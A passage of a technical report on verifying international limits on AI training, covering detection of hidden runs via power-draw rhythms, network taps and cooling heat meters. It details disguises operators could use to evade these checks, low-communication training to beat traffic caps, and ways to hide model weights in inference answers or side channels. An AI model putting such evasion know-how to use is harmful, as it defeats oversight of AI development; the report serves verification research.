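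The tracker detected at least 96% of training windows at every level of cadence drift, and all of them when the drift was mild. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with more. Another standard test of this kind never detected more than 3%. The 1% false-alarm rate is an estimate from 200 traces, two of which exceeded the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

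### The meter has to be fast

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It detected only 33% of training windows with one reading a second, and only 32% with one-second averages.

Averaging hides the rhythm because a one-second average of a one-second cycle always includes the whole high-power phase and the whole pause, so it never changes. In general, averaging over $\tau$ seconds multiplies the height of a rhythm with frequency $f$ by

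$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|.$$

At 1 Hz, a half-second average keeps 64% of the swing and a one-second average keeps none.

Billing doesn't require this speed, and much of the monitoring equipment companies already have is also too slow. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) compares grid operators' ordinary control systems with phasor measurement units, instruments at substations that track voltage and current many times a second.

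| Readings | Interval | Fast enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility's check of planned against actual use | 5–15 minutes | No | Choukse and colleagues |
| Private metering for Belgium's grid operator | 4 seconds | No | Elia |
| Grid control systems | 1–5 seconds | No | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Rack power supplies in a large GPU cluster | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | No | *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* |
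| Phasor measurement units | 1/30 to 1/120 of a second | Yes | Chatterjee and colleagues |

The meter does not have to be very accurate. In the simulation, the fluctuations from inference had about 10,000 times the power of the meter's noise at the frequencies that matter. A verifier could therefore use a revenue-grade meter for the energy total and a cheaper, faster instrument for the cadence, or one device for both.

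Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes. Without such a filter, cadences above 1 Hz appear at false, lower frequencies, where the tracker still finds them. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. But without a filter, unrelated fast oscillations can also appear at false frequencies. In October 2024, an instrument that gave 30 readings a second recorded a 7.5 Hz oscillation of 25 MW at a Texas cryptocurrency mine. A faster recorder there showed that the true oscillation was about 23 Hz and 50 MW. A verifier is therefore better off with a meter much faster than the minimum.

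### Rhythms recorded at real data centers

Ko and Zhu could not test their training model against recordings from a large facility because companies keep such data private. They took the model's figures from published measurements, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta said its output matched their experience. The inference model has less support. The tracker's developers built it from descriptions of serving software and have not compared it with measured power. They deliberately made the inference noisy by treating the whole facility as a single serving system instead of many independent ones, which should make the test harder for the tracker.

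The shortage of data is widespread. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave electrically and found that almost all simulations of such oscillations use power profiles that are either synthetic or derived from computer telemetry.

There are a few real recordings of power draw. Choukse and colleagues show the power of H100 racks during a large training job, with most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) uses about a year of readings from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy for a data center rated at 100 MW. In July 2025, power on a nearby transmission line began to swing by 10–15 MW just after another line went out of service, which looked like a fault in the grid. A 24-hour recording showed the same rhythm at the data center before the outage. The outage had only sent more of the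 data center's power through the line the operators were watching.

The rhythm changed several times over the year. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz during the outage, but 0.2 Hz was the most common. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The 0.2 Hz rhythm drifted continuously in December 2024 but was steady in 2025. Mishra and colleagues do not say what the data center was computing, so these recordings show that a strong, slow rhythm can reach the grid, but they do not show that training caused it.

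The tracker ignores everything below 0.3 Hz. If training caused the 0.2 Hz rhythm, the tracker would miss its main frequency, though it might find weaker signals at multiples such as 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. Choukse and colleagues write that the cycle can last from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. The largest runs, which matter most to an agreement, could therefore fall outside the search range. A verifier could search lower frequencies but would need longer frames, because a 16-second frame contains only about three cycles at 0.2 Hz.

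The instruments belonged to Dominion, the utility, so a verifier might be able to get suitable recordings without entering the data center. It would have to trust the utility, and a verifier in an agreement between rival states probably would not trust a utility in the other state.

### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

The study simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. Seven of the eight could hide a large share of training windows from a test for a fixed frequency, and one of them hid 88% of the windows without slowing the training. The tracker still caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings.

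| Disguise | Lowest share of windows caught by the tracker | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the cadence, shifting the start of iterations, softening changes in power, raising power during pauses, or adding other jobs | 100% | Mostly not measured |
| Making the cadence drift | 97% | Training takes several times as long at strong settings |
| Adding random pauses | 76% | Training takes 2.6 times as long |
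| Varying the work in each iteration | 45%, or 27% in a later version | No loss of speed, but the model learns less from the same computation |

The perfect score against adding other jobs doesn't show that a small training run could be found in a building full of inference, which the researchers did not test. In their test, the power taken from the main training run went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own. A separate test mixed training half and half with unrelated work, and the classifiers detected the training in every trace. In the example facility, 300 accelerators training together would cause a swing of about 72 kW, compared with 48 kW of random variation from inference. The training swing would be concentrated near one frequency, so the tracker might find it even though the energy total could not. This comparison assumes that the inference servers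 are independent.

Varying the work per iteration is the only effective disguise that doesn't slow the chips, unlike the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested at the chip's cable. It costs the operator in another way, because some iterations use much larger batches than others. A common model of training says that a step on a batch of $B$ examples makes a fraction

$$h(B) = \frac{B}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}$$

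of the progress of an ideal step, where $B_{\text{noise}}$ depends on the task. With a batch of size $B_{\text{noise}}$, a step makes half the ideal progress. Doubling the batch doubles the computation but raises the progress only to two thirds. If batch sizes vary while their average stays the same, the large batches waste more than the small ones save.

The researchers measured this overhead by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. With the version that hid 73% of windows, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings for both sides. The version that hid 55% needed 267% more. If the 93% figure applied to the example facility, matching the result of an undisguised run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 37 months instead of 19.

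The overhead measured on the small model may not apply to a large run. The formula implies that the overhead is small when an operator's normal batches are well below $B_{\text{noise}}$, because progress is then almost proportional to batch size. For the version that hid 55% of windows, the formula gave overheads from 53% to 184%, depending on $B_{\text{noise}}$. But it predicted 163% for the small model, where the measured overhead was 267%, so its estimates are unreliable and could be too high or too low.

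### Adding up evidence over a day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a verifier gets many chances to catch a training run. But at a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a compliant operator would face about three false alarms a day.

The researchers therefore combine the windows into one measure of evidence. They first compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference windows:

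$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of inference windows that scored at least as high}}{5001}.$$

They then convert $p$ into a factor,

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

The evidence starts at 1. After each window, the verifier multiplies it by that window's factor, and it raises an alarm if the result exceeds 1,000. A window that scores in the top 1% of inference windows multiplies the evidence by 5, while one in the middle multiplies it by 0.71. The evidence grows only when a window scores in the top quarter. The verifier can therefore detect a run from many slightly unusual windows, even if few of them would raise an alarm alone.

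For a compliant operator, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average factor is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dp}{2\sqrt{p}} = 1.$$

If the data center is compliant, the evidence does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of compliant operation, which is consistent with that limit.

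The test caught 44% of runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Within six hours, it caught every run that used the version that hid 55% of windows.

Watching for longer would help little against the strongest disguise. Of 200 runs, 26 escaped detection for the whole day, and 25 of those looked so much like inference that the evidence of training did not grow on average, so the test would never have flagged them. A better statistic might catch some of them. Adding up all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of single windows from 28% to 36%.

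The 87% figure may also be too favorable to the verifier. Whether a run escaped detection depended largely on its cadence, which the researchers drew at random. An operator has some control over the cadence and, in this study, knows exactly how the detector works. The researchers tested each disguise separately and did not let the operator combine it with the cadence hardest to detect.

The 0.1% limit for compliant operators depends on the windows being independent. At a real site, a background job with a regular rhythm could run for weeks and raise the score of every window. In Mishra and colleagues' study, each pattern at the data center lasted for days, so a verifier would have to calibrate the test on long recordings from the same facility.

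### Other causes of the same rhythm

An alarm shows that the building's power has a persistent rhythm, which training may or may not have caused. The researchers simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including a scientific program, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth. Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score each labeled at least 97% of the resulting power traces as training. Faster readings would not distinguish every such load from training, since a program can perform all the steps of training and then discard the result.

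Some permitted AI work could also cause false alarms. Servers that only process prompts may develop a regular cycle when demand is constant. Bulk jobs, such as running a model on a large set of test questions, may also develop one. An agreement might also permit fine-tuning or small training runs. The tracker could detect the rhythm of these runs but not their size, and energy totals give only a loose bound on the amount of computation, as Kimpson and colleagues showed.

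Hardware can produce rhythms too. The A100's power control causes one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varies. This should matter less in a large facility, because thousands of controllers would not act in step. But other equipment can affect a whole site at once. Cheerla describes an oscillation at 14.7–14.8 Hz that spread from an area of Virginia with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The facility's owner traced it to the servers' backup battery systems. A meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would show a 14.7 Hz oscillation as a 0.7 Hz rhythm, in the middle of the range for training.

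Gravitational-wave astronomers keep lists of frequencies at which their instruments produce false signals. A verifier could make a similar list for each facility, but would need access to the hardware. An operator that knew the list could also shift the power fluctuations from its training to one of the listed frequencies.

### Power smoothing and batteries

Operators have good reasons to remove the rhythm even if they have nothing to hide. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies at which small, regular changes in load can build up into large oscillations. Chatterjee and colleagues list limits that North American grid companies have proposed for large loads. The proposed limit in Texas, for example, would prevent a load from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within five seconds. The 1.2 MW swing in the example facility would be well within that limit. But if 100,000 such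 accelerators trained one model, the swing would be 24 MW, so the facilities of most interest to a verifier are also the most likely to need smoothing.

One method is to give the chips extra calculations during the pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that software that does this completely removed the training pulses of a very large cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%. Oracle reports in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that it uses similar software on real training jobs. NVIDIA's GB200 chips can also keep their own power above a set minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a high minimum increased energy use by 10.5%.

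These results are hard to reconcile with the tracker's perfect score against operators that raise power during pauses. The simulated disguise may have left small irregularities that real smoothing removes, or a trace that looks flat on a chart may still contain a weak rhythm that the tracker could find. Nobody has published a test of the tracker on power from a smoothed cluster. In the simulation, detection fell by at most two percentage points when the electrical system removed half the swing near the cadence, but it fell to 45–63% when the system removed 90% or more near 1 Hz.

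Batteries and similar stores can flatten the load without wasting calculations. They charge while the chips pause and discharge while the chips compute. If the pauses take up a third of each one-second cycle in the example, flattening the 1.2 MW swing would take only

$$1.2 \text{ MW} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \text{ s} \approx 0.27 \text{ MJ},$$

or about 0.07 kWh, roughly what a laptop battery holds. The difficulty is the power, since the store would have to charge at 800 kW and discharge at 400 kW, about 2.6 million times a month. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, built a 10 kW prototype that smooths the power of a rack without changes to the training software. For larger battery installations, *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes accurate control as an unsolved problem.

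A verifier can still detect the training rhythm by placing a meter between the store and the chips. It could also meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm to keep the building's power flat. Either way, one or a few meters would be enough if the store served the whole building or a row of racks. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage. In the example, the verifier would then need fast meters inside more than 300 racks. An agreement could avoid this by requiring operators to put their storage outside the racks.

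Moving the meter does not help if the chips fill the pauses with extra calculations, because their own power draw is then already flat. But they still have to exchange gradients over the network.

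## Comparing network traffic with the declared work

Servers in a training run exchange gradients, so they normally send each other far more data than servers that answer users' questions, even if the operator flattens their power draw. A verifier can measure this traffic with network taps.

### Three layers of the network

The table gives approximate data rates for the three layers of a data center's network. The rates for layers inside the building come from Baker and colleagues. The rate for outside links comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a tap for those links.

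| Layer | Rate at one tap | What a tap could record | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server | Terabytes per second | Nearly all the data the chips exchange | Proprietary links that are very hard to modify |
| Between servers | About 100 GB per second | Volume, timing, samples of content | Too much data to store |
| Out of the building | About 12 GB per second | Volume, timing, a hash of all content | Shows results, not the work inside |

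The simplest taps count bytes and log when they pass, which takes almost no storage and works even if the data is encrypted. Recording content needs far more storage. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap inside the data center would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples.

A tap can also record hashes of the traffic instead of its content. Each hash is a commitment, because the operator can't later substitute different data that matches it.

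### The traffic that training requires

Suppose the operator of the example facility secretly trains a model with $N$ = 70 billion parameters on 5,000 accelerators. Each replica (a full copy of the model) occupies four servers, or 32 accelerators, so there are 156 replicas. With 16-bit numbers, the gradient takes two bytes per parameter, or 140 GB in total.

In a standard exchange, the $R$ replicas divide the gradient into $R$ slices. They first pass slices around and add them up until each replica holds the finished total for one slice. They then pass the finished slices around until every replica has them all. In each of the two rounds, a replica sends all but one of its slices, so the traffic per replica and step is

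$$2 \times \frac{R-1}{R} \times 2N \approx 4N = 280 \text{ GB}.$$

At 40% utilization, the 5,000 accelerators process 4.8 million tokens a second. If each step takes one second, every server sends about 70 GB a second, not counting traffic between the four servers of a replica.

Inference needs to send out only a few bytes per token. Cankaya and colleagues point out that chatbot services usually wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting so that users can see the answer as it appears. A 70-billion-parameter model fits in one server, so copies on different servers have nothing to exchange. At the same utilization, a server would process about 23,000 tokens a second and send out at most 4.6 MB a second, about 15,000 times less than in training.

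### Traffic per unit of energy

The ratio of traffic to computation depends on only a few quantities. If each replica processes $m$ tokens per step, training takes $6Nm$ operations and sends $4N$ bytes. Inference takes $2N$ operations per token and sends $k$ bytes. The traffic per operation is therefore

$$\text{training: } \frac{4N}{6Nm} = \frac{2}{3m}, \qquad \text{inference: } \frac{k}{2N}.$$

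Dividing the traffic per operation by the energy per operation gives the traffic per joule. A verifier can measure this ratio by counting the bytes a server sends and metering its electricity. The busy server in the example, which draws 8 kW, would send about 2 GB per kilowatt-hour during inference and 31,000 GB per kilowatt-hour during standard training.

This check can find training runs too small to show up in an energy total. If 300 accelerators drew the unexplained 300 kW in the example, each of their servers would still send over 60 GB a second.

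Traffic on the outside links provides a second check, because declared inference should produce output. If all 37 trillion declared tokens were answers, about 2.9 GB a second should leave the building. An operator that trained a model instead would have fewer real answers to send. It could send made-up text to make up the difference, but the verifier would catch this if it reran a random sample of the declared work.

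With a standard exchange, an operator can lower the traffic per operation only by processing more tokens between exchanges. The model size $N$ cancels out of the training formula, so changing it doesn't help. To match the traffic from inference, $m$ would have to be 15,000 times larger, and a month of training would include only about 170 updates. As with the very large batches discussed earlier, most of that computation would be wasted.

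### Estimating operations from transfer volume

Traffic also seems to be a poor guide to the amount of training, because the formula gives the same $4N$ bytes per step whether the chips have processed a thousand tokens or a million.

A small experiment with two V100s, an older NVIDIA data center GPU, gave results consistent with this. The researcher trained language models in 88 configurations and estimated the number of operations from the chips' own readings of power, memory activity and data transfers between the two GPUs. The first version of the estimate was

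$$C \approx \frac{E - a\,D_{\text{memory}} - c\,D_{\text{link}} - P_0\,t}{r},$$

where $E$ is the energy used above idle, $D_{\text{memory}}$ and $D_{\text{link}}$ are the amounts of data moved to and from memory and between the GPUs, and $t$ is the duration. The researcher fitted the constants $a$, $c$, $P_0$ and $r$ to two thirds of the configurations and tested the formula on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

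| Readings used | Method | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Power, memory activity, transfers | Formula | 15.1% |
| Power, memory activity | Formula | 15.1% |
| Power | Formula | 12.9% |
| Power, memory activity, transfers | Small neural network | 10.4% |

Adding the transfers did not improve the formula. The neural network did better, but its estimates were also the easiest to distort. The most effective disguise the researcher tried raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. Even the 10.4% error applies only to two GPUs running training code that the researcher had written. A verifier should therefore use traffic mainly to find out what kind of work ran and rely on other evidence for the amount.

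### Checking the content of the traffic

The volume of traffic alone can't show whether the data is what the operator says it is. Baker and colleagues outline a protocol in which taps record random samples of everything that enters or leaves each accelerator, including the small programs it runs. The verifier runs some of these programs on secured chips to confirm that they do what they appear to do. It then has to show that the samples could have come only from the declared code, a step that Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

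Confidential computing makes this comparison harder because it can encrypt the data that passes between accelerators. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing the keys only to chips that the operator supervises. Alternatively, the operator could leave confidential computing off in normal use and run occasional tests on a small share of the hardware. This would keep the traffic readable but lose some of the benefits of attestation.

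Cankaya's system divides an inference facility into pods of a few hundred accelerators and taps only the links that carry prompts and answers in and out of each pod, so it does not monitor most of the traffic between servers. The system repeats randomly chosen jobs to check the operator's logs, which also shows how much memory and computing capacity a job needs. The verifier can add up these needs and compare the total with what the pod could have done, a method Cankaya calls resource accounting.

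For a facility that openly trains models, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the fast links inside it. Tapping the links would probably require sampling light from the optical fibers, and engineers are still testing whether this works at current speeds.

Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap for two parties that don't trust each other's electronics. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibers, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. The device also rewrites parts of each data packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in the addressing or timing. Nobody has built the device yet, but the researchers simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical outside link runs at 100,000 megabits a second, and other groups have built similar packet-rewriting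 devices that run at that speed.

### Limiting what answers can conceal

A tap on the outside links is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving, but it can't stop the training itself, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. An operator might still hide a trained model in ordinary-looking answers by choosing words that encode its weights.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a way to limit how much hidden information such answers can carry. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well, since better predictions leave less room for a hidden message.

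Information theory gives a way to measure this room. If the repeated computation assigns probability $p_t$ to the token that the operator sent at position $t$, the unexplained information in the whole output is

$$U = -\sum_t \log_2 p_t \text{ bits}.$$

A perfectly predicted token adds nothing. A token that could equally well have been any of 150,000 others adds about 17 bits.

Perfect prediction is difficult because chips round their results in slightly different ways. Using results from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a good check leaves about 0.1 bits per token unpredicted. The table applies these figures to the example, assuming that all 14 million tokens a second are answers and that the operator wants to smuggle out a 70-billion-parameter model's 140 GB of weights.

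| Check on the answers | Unexplained bits per token | Hidden data rate | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 240 Mbit per second | 77 minutes |
| Approximate repetition | 0.1 | 1.4 Mbit per second | 9 days |
| Exact repetition | 0 | None | Not possible through the answers |

The last row matters because nine days is a short delay after a training run of many months. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya argues that the detailed records described earlier make exact repetition possible. The check then either passes or fails, and the operator can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

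Even exact repetition can miss small leaks. An operator could leak data by faking a hardware failure at a chosen point in an answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That rate is too slow to export a model, but an operator could keep the model inside the building, use it there and send out only a short conclusion, such as the answer to a research question.

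The ICML paper gives only a design and a plan for a prototype. Another paper at the same conference, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, aims to rule out the training itself with a test based on how results depend on earlier work. Each answer produced by inference needs only fixed weights, a limited input and a limited amount of computation, while a newly trained model depends on everything the training run has done so far. The paper argues that even specially designed training algorithms could not pass such a test.

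### Training that communicates rarely

The strongest challenge to counting bytes comes from methods that let each replica train on its own for many steps before sharing its updates. The best known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). A newer variant, SparseLoCo, reached a lower final loss than DiLoCo with less traffic in tests with 15 to 100 steps between exchanges (*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, 2025).

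Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant had at least eight B200s and shared its changes to the weights once every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position. It kept the rest and added them to later changes. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, one such update would take

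$$70 \times 10^9 \times \frac{64}{4096} \times \frac{14}{8} \approx 1.9 \text{ GB}.$$

Over the same 30 steps, a replica in standard training would send 8,400 GB, about 4,400 times as much. In the example, each server would send about 16 MB a second, only three or four times as much as an inference server.

However, every replica has to receive all the others' updates. With 156 replicas, this comes to about 2.5 GB a second per server, so the verifier should count incoming data too. An operator could reduce this incoming traffic by using fewer, larger replicas, or by adding up the updates before passing them on.

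Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the scores don't show how much the rare exchanges reduced quality.

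*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that cost with a simulator based on published experiments. The simulator models an operator that spreads a run over many small sites, each with computing power equal to at most 16 H100s. The table shows the cheapest hardware that could complete the equivalent of $10^{25}$ operations of ordinary training within about two years.

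| Connection speed of each site | Number of sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit per second | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit per second | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit per second | 34 | $31 million |
| 1,000 Mbit per second | 16 | $13 million |

At 100 Mbit a second, the run costs about three times as much as it would at a single site. Larger runs are less efficient. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost $3.8 billion, and because each site has little memory, the operator would have to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be only as good as one from a well-planned run of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

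These figures are uncertain because the simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than 0.5% of $10^{26}$. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also found a trade-off between keeping the chips busy and model quality on slow connections. But the methods are improving, and Ansari cites doubts about whether limits on networking will remain useful.

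In the example, how low the traffic cap can be depends heavily on the formatting of the answers. Sixteen busy accelerators that send 200 bytes per token need 73 Mbit a second, and the table shows that a cap high enough for this would also allow low-communication training with a moderate loss of efficiency. If the operator added the formatting after the data had passed the tap, four bytes per token would be enough, and the cap could be about 1.5 Mbit a second, well below the slowest connection in the table.

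The timing of the exchanges helps the verifier less. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, shared updates once every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that operators could delay exchanges further to hide the pattern. Rare exchanges also weaken the regular swings in the building's power draw, because the replicas no longer pause together. If the 156 replicas paused independently, the swing in the example would fall from 1.2 MW to about 0.1 MW.

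Content checks are more effective against these methods. Rahman considers internet traffic monitoring easy to evade, partly because the data is encrypted and could be almost anything. But the operator of a monitored pod has to explain the data. If 0.1 bits per token go unexplained, a pod of 256 accelerators could hide about 73,000 bits a second in its answers. At that rate, one 1.9 GB update would take more than two days to leave the pod, while Covenant-72B's method requires an update every 30 steps.

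### Training inside one server or pod

An operator can avoid traffic between servers by training on a single server, but training then takes much longer. At 40% utilization, eight accelerators perform about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations a month and would need 1,000 years to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

The limit is looser for newer hardware, which connects more chips directly. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack. At the speed Rahman lists, a rack would still need about 50 years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, but only six months to reach $10^{24}$, the ceiling in the treaty proposal that Rahman examines. A pod of 256 accelerators in the example could reach that ceiling in four months. Smaller pods would allow less hidden training but require more taps, and they might be too small for the largest models. Probes on the chips' power cables could still detect training inside a pod.

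### Inference and reinforcement learning with heavy traffic

Some honestly declared inference also sends large amounts of data between servers. Operators often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another. The first group then sends the second the intermediate results that the model stores for each token. In a model with Covenant-72B's design, which has 80 layers, these take about 330 kilobytes per token in 16-bit numbers. A server that processed 23,000 prompt tokens a second would send 7.5 GB a second, which is still about a ninth of the rate in standard training.

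Counting bytes without allowing for this practice would raise false alarms, but allowing for it could let low-communication training pass. The operator can avoid the problem by keeping both groups of servers inside one pod, so that the heavy traffic never crosses a tap. Otherwise, the operator would have to declare which servers do which job. Traffic should then flow mainly from the first group to the second, whereas training replicas both send and receive.

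Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it mixes inference with training. Most servers may generate answers while a smaller group scores them, updates the model and sends out the new weights. The servers generating answers look like ordinary inference servers except that they receive these weights. Receiving a new 140 GB copy every ten minutes would average 230 MB a second, about 50 times what an inference server sends out.

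The operator could reduce this traffic by sending only small, low-rank changes, but that would restrict what the model can learn. It could also update the model in another building and send the weights in over the internet, because the tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues does not limit hidden data entering the data center. Recomputing some of the answers would still help, since a model with changed weights would not reliably reproduce the declared model's outputs.

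### Links that bypass the taps

All these checks work only if no data takes another route. An undeclared fiber could carry a whole training run's traffic, and only an inspection of the cabling would find it. A person could also carry a 140 GB model out on a memory card. Cankaya's system therefore constantly monitors who enters the building and which devices they touch.

Servers can also send signals by radio, sound or small changes in their power draw. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the fastest of these channels and recommends jamming and filters to keep hidden signals below about 1,000 bits a second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At that rate, one compressed update would take almost six months to send and the full weights about 35 years.

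Taps also can't detect accelerators that the operator never connected to the monitored network. If they have their own power supply, the electricity meters would miss them too, but the accelerators would still give off heat.

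## Comparing cooling load with metered electricity

Chips store almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat immediately, and the cooling system has to remove it. A verifier can measure this heat to get a second estimate of the electrical load. This estimate also includes machines that run on an unmetered supply, provided they share the same cooling.

### The heat balance

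In many data centers, water carries the heat out of the halls. The heat removed per second is

$$Q = \dot{m}\, c\, \Delta T,$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the mass of water that flows past each second, $c$ is its specific heat (4.19 kJ per kilogram per °C) and $\Delta T$ is the rise in its temperature. If water takes up the whole 6 MW computing load in the example and warms by 10 °C, the flow must be

$$\dot{m} = \frac{6{,}000 \text{ kW}}{4.19 \times 10} \approx 143 \text{ kg per second}.$$

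An error of 0.1 °C in the temperature rise changes the result by 1%, or 60 kW. If the operator pumped the water twice as fast, it would warm by only 5 °C, and the same error would change the result by 120 kW.

Nuclear inspectors use a similar measurement. *Verifying the Research*, an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a monitor that uses coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium a research reactor has produced. This works because a given reactor's plutonium production is closely tied to its heat output. Computation is much less closely tied to heat, because the energy used per operation varies.

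### The accuracy of heat meters

A heat meter has a flow sensor, a pair of temperature sensors and a calculator. OIML's *Heat meters* (2002), an international recommendation based on the 1997 edition of the European standard for these meters, EN 1434, limits the error of each part. In the table, $\Delta T_{\min}$ is the smallest temperature difference the meter can measure within its error limits, here 3 °C. The flow sensor belongs to accuracy class 2 and runs at the highest flow it can handle continuously.

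| Part | Largest permitted error | At a 10 °C rise | At a 5 °C rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0.5% + $\Delta T_{\min}/\Delta T$ | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Temperature sensors | 0.5% + 3 $\Delta T_{\min}/\Delta T$ | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Flow sensor | About 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Whole meter | Sum of the three | 4.2% | 5.4% |

In the example, 4.2% is about 250 kW, five times the error cautiously assumed for the electricity meter. If the three errors were independent and each at its limit, they would combine to about 2.6%, or 155 kW. These limits apply to laboratory tests of the meter. Where national rules set separate limits for meters in service, OIML doubles the figures, which would allow an error of 500 kW.

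*Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026) introduced the first requirements in European Union law for heat meters in cooling systems. Member states must apply them from October 2028.

In *Heat meter accuracy testing*, a study for the UK government, Butler, Abela and Martin (2016) tested meters under good and bad installation conditions. They combined the results with audit records of how often each fault occurs, and estimated an overall error between −5.9% and +2.8% with 95% confidence. If this range applied to the example, a true load of 6 MW would give a reading between 5.65 and 6.17 MW. It may not apply, however, because the tests used small meters from heating systems, and the example's flow of 143 kg per second needs a pipe about 30 cm wide.

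Temperature sensors caused some of the largest errors. When Butler and colleagues inserted them into the water, the error in energy averaged 3%. With sensors strapped to the outside of the pipe, it averaged 9%, and reached up to 60% when the two sensors in a pair were mounted differently. The more accurate method is harder for a visiting inspector, who could strap on a sensor in minutes but would need the operator's help to open a pipe. The 2022 edition of EN 1434-1, as published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2022), does not cover surface-mounted sensors.

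### Checking the heat meters against each other

Many cooling plants have two water loops. A chiller takes heat from the loop that serves the halls and passes it to a second loop that leads outdoors, together with the energy its compressor uses. The readings should therefore satisfy

$$Q_{\text{outdoor loop}} = Q_{\text{hall loop}} + P_{\text{compressor}}.$$

In Singapore, the Building and Construction Authority's *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023) requires the two sides to agree within 5% for at least 80% of the readings, taken every minute during a week's normal operating hours. The plant's temperature sensors must also agree with a calibrated one to within 0.07 °C on average. The code exempts data centers, but BCA-IMDA's *Green Mark for New Data Centres* (2019), a certification scheme, included the same 5% test.

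In the code's worked example of 22 readings, the two sides differ by as much as 6.8% in a single minute, but by only 1.6% over the whole period. The test also makes cheating harder, because an operator would have to distort the readings from both loops consistently to understate the heat. It doesn't work for air-cooled chillers, which have no second water loop.

The verifier can find a constant percentage bias in the heat meter by comparing heat with metered electricity at two known loads. Suppose the halls draw 2 MW when idle and 10 MW at full load, the heat meter reads 4% too high, and undeclared machines on a separate supply add 1 MW of heat at both loads. The heat readings would be 3.12 and 11.44 MW. The reading rises by 8.32 MW for 8 MW of added electricity, which reveals the 4% bias. Extrapolating to zero electricity leaves a reading of 1.04 MW of heat with no metered source. If the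 operator switched the undeclared machines off for the test, the verifier could still calibrate the heat meter.

### Heat that takes another route or arrives late

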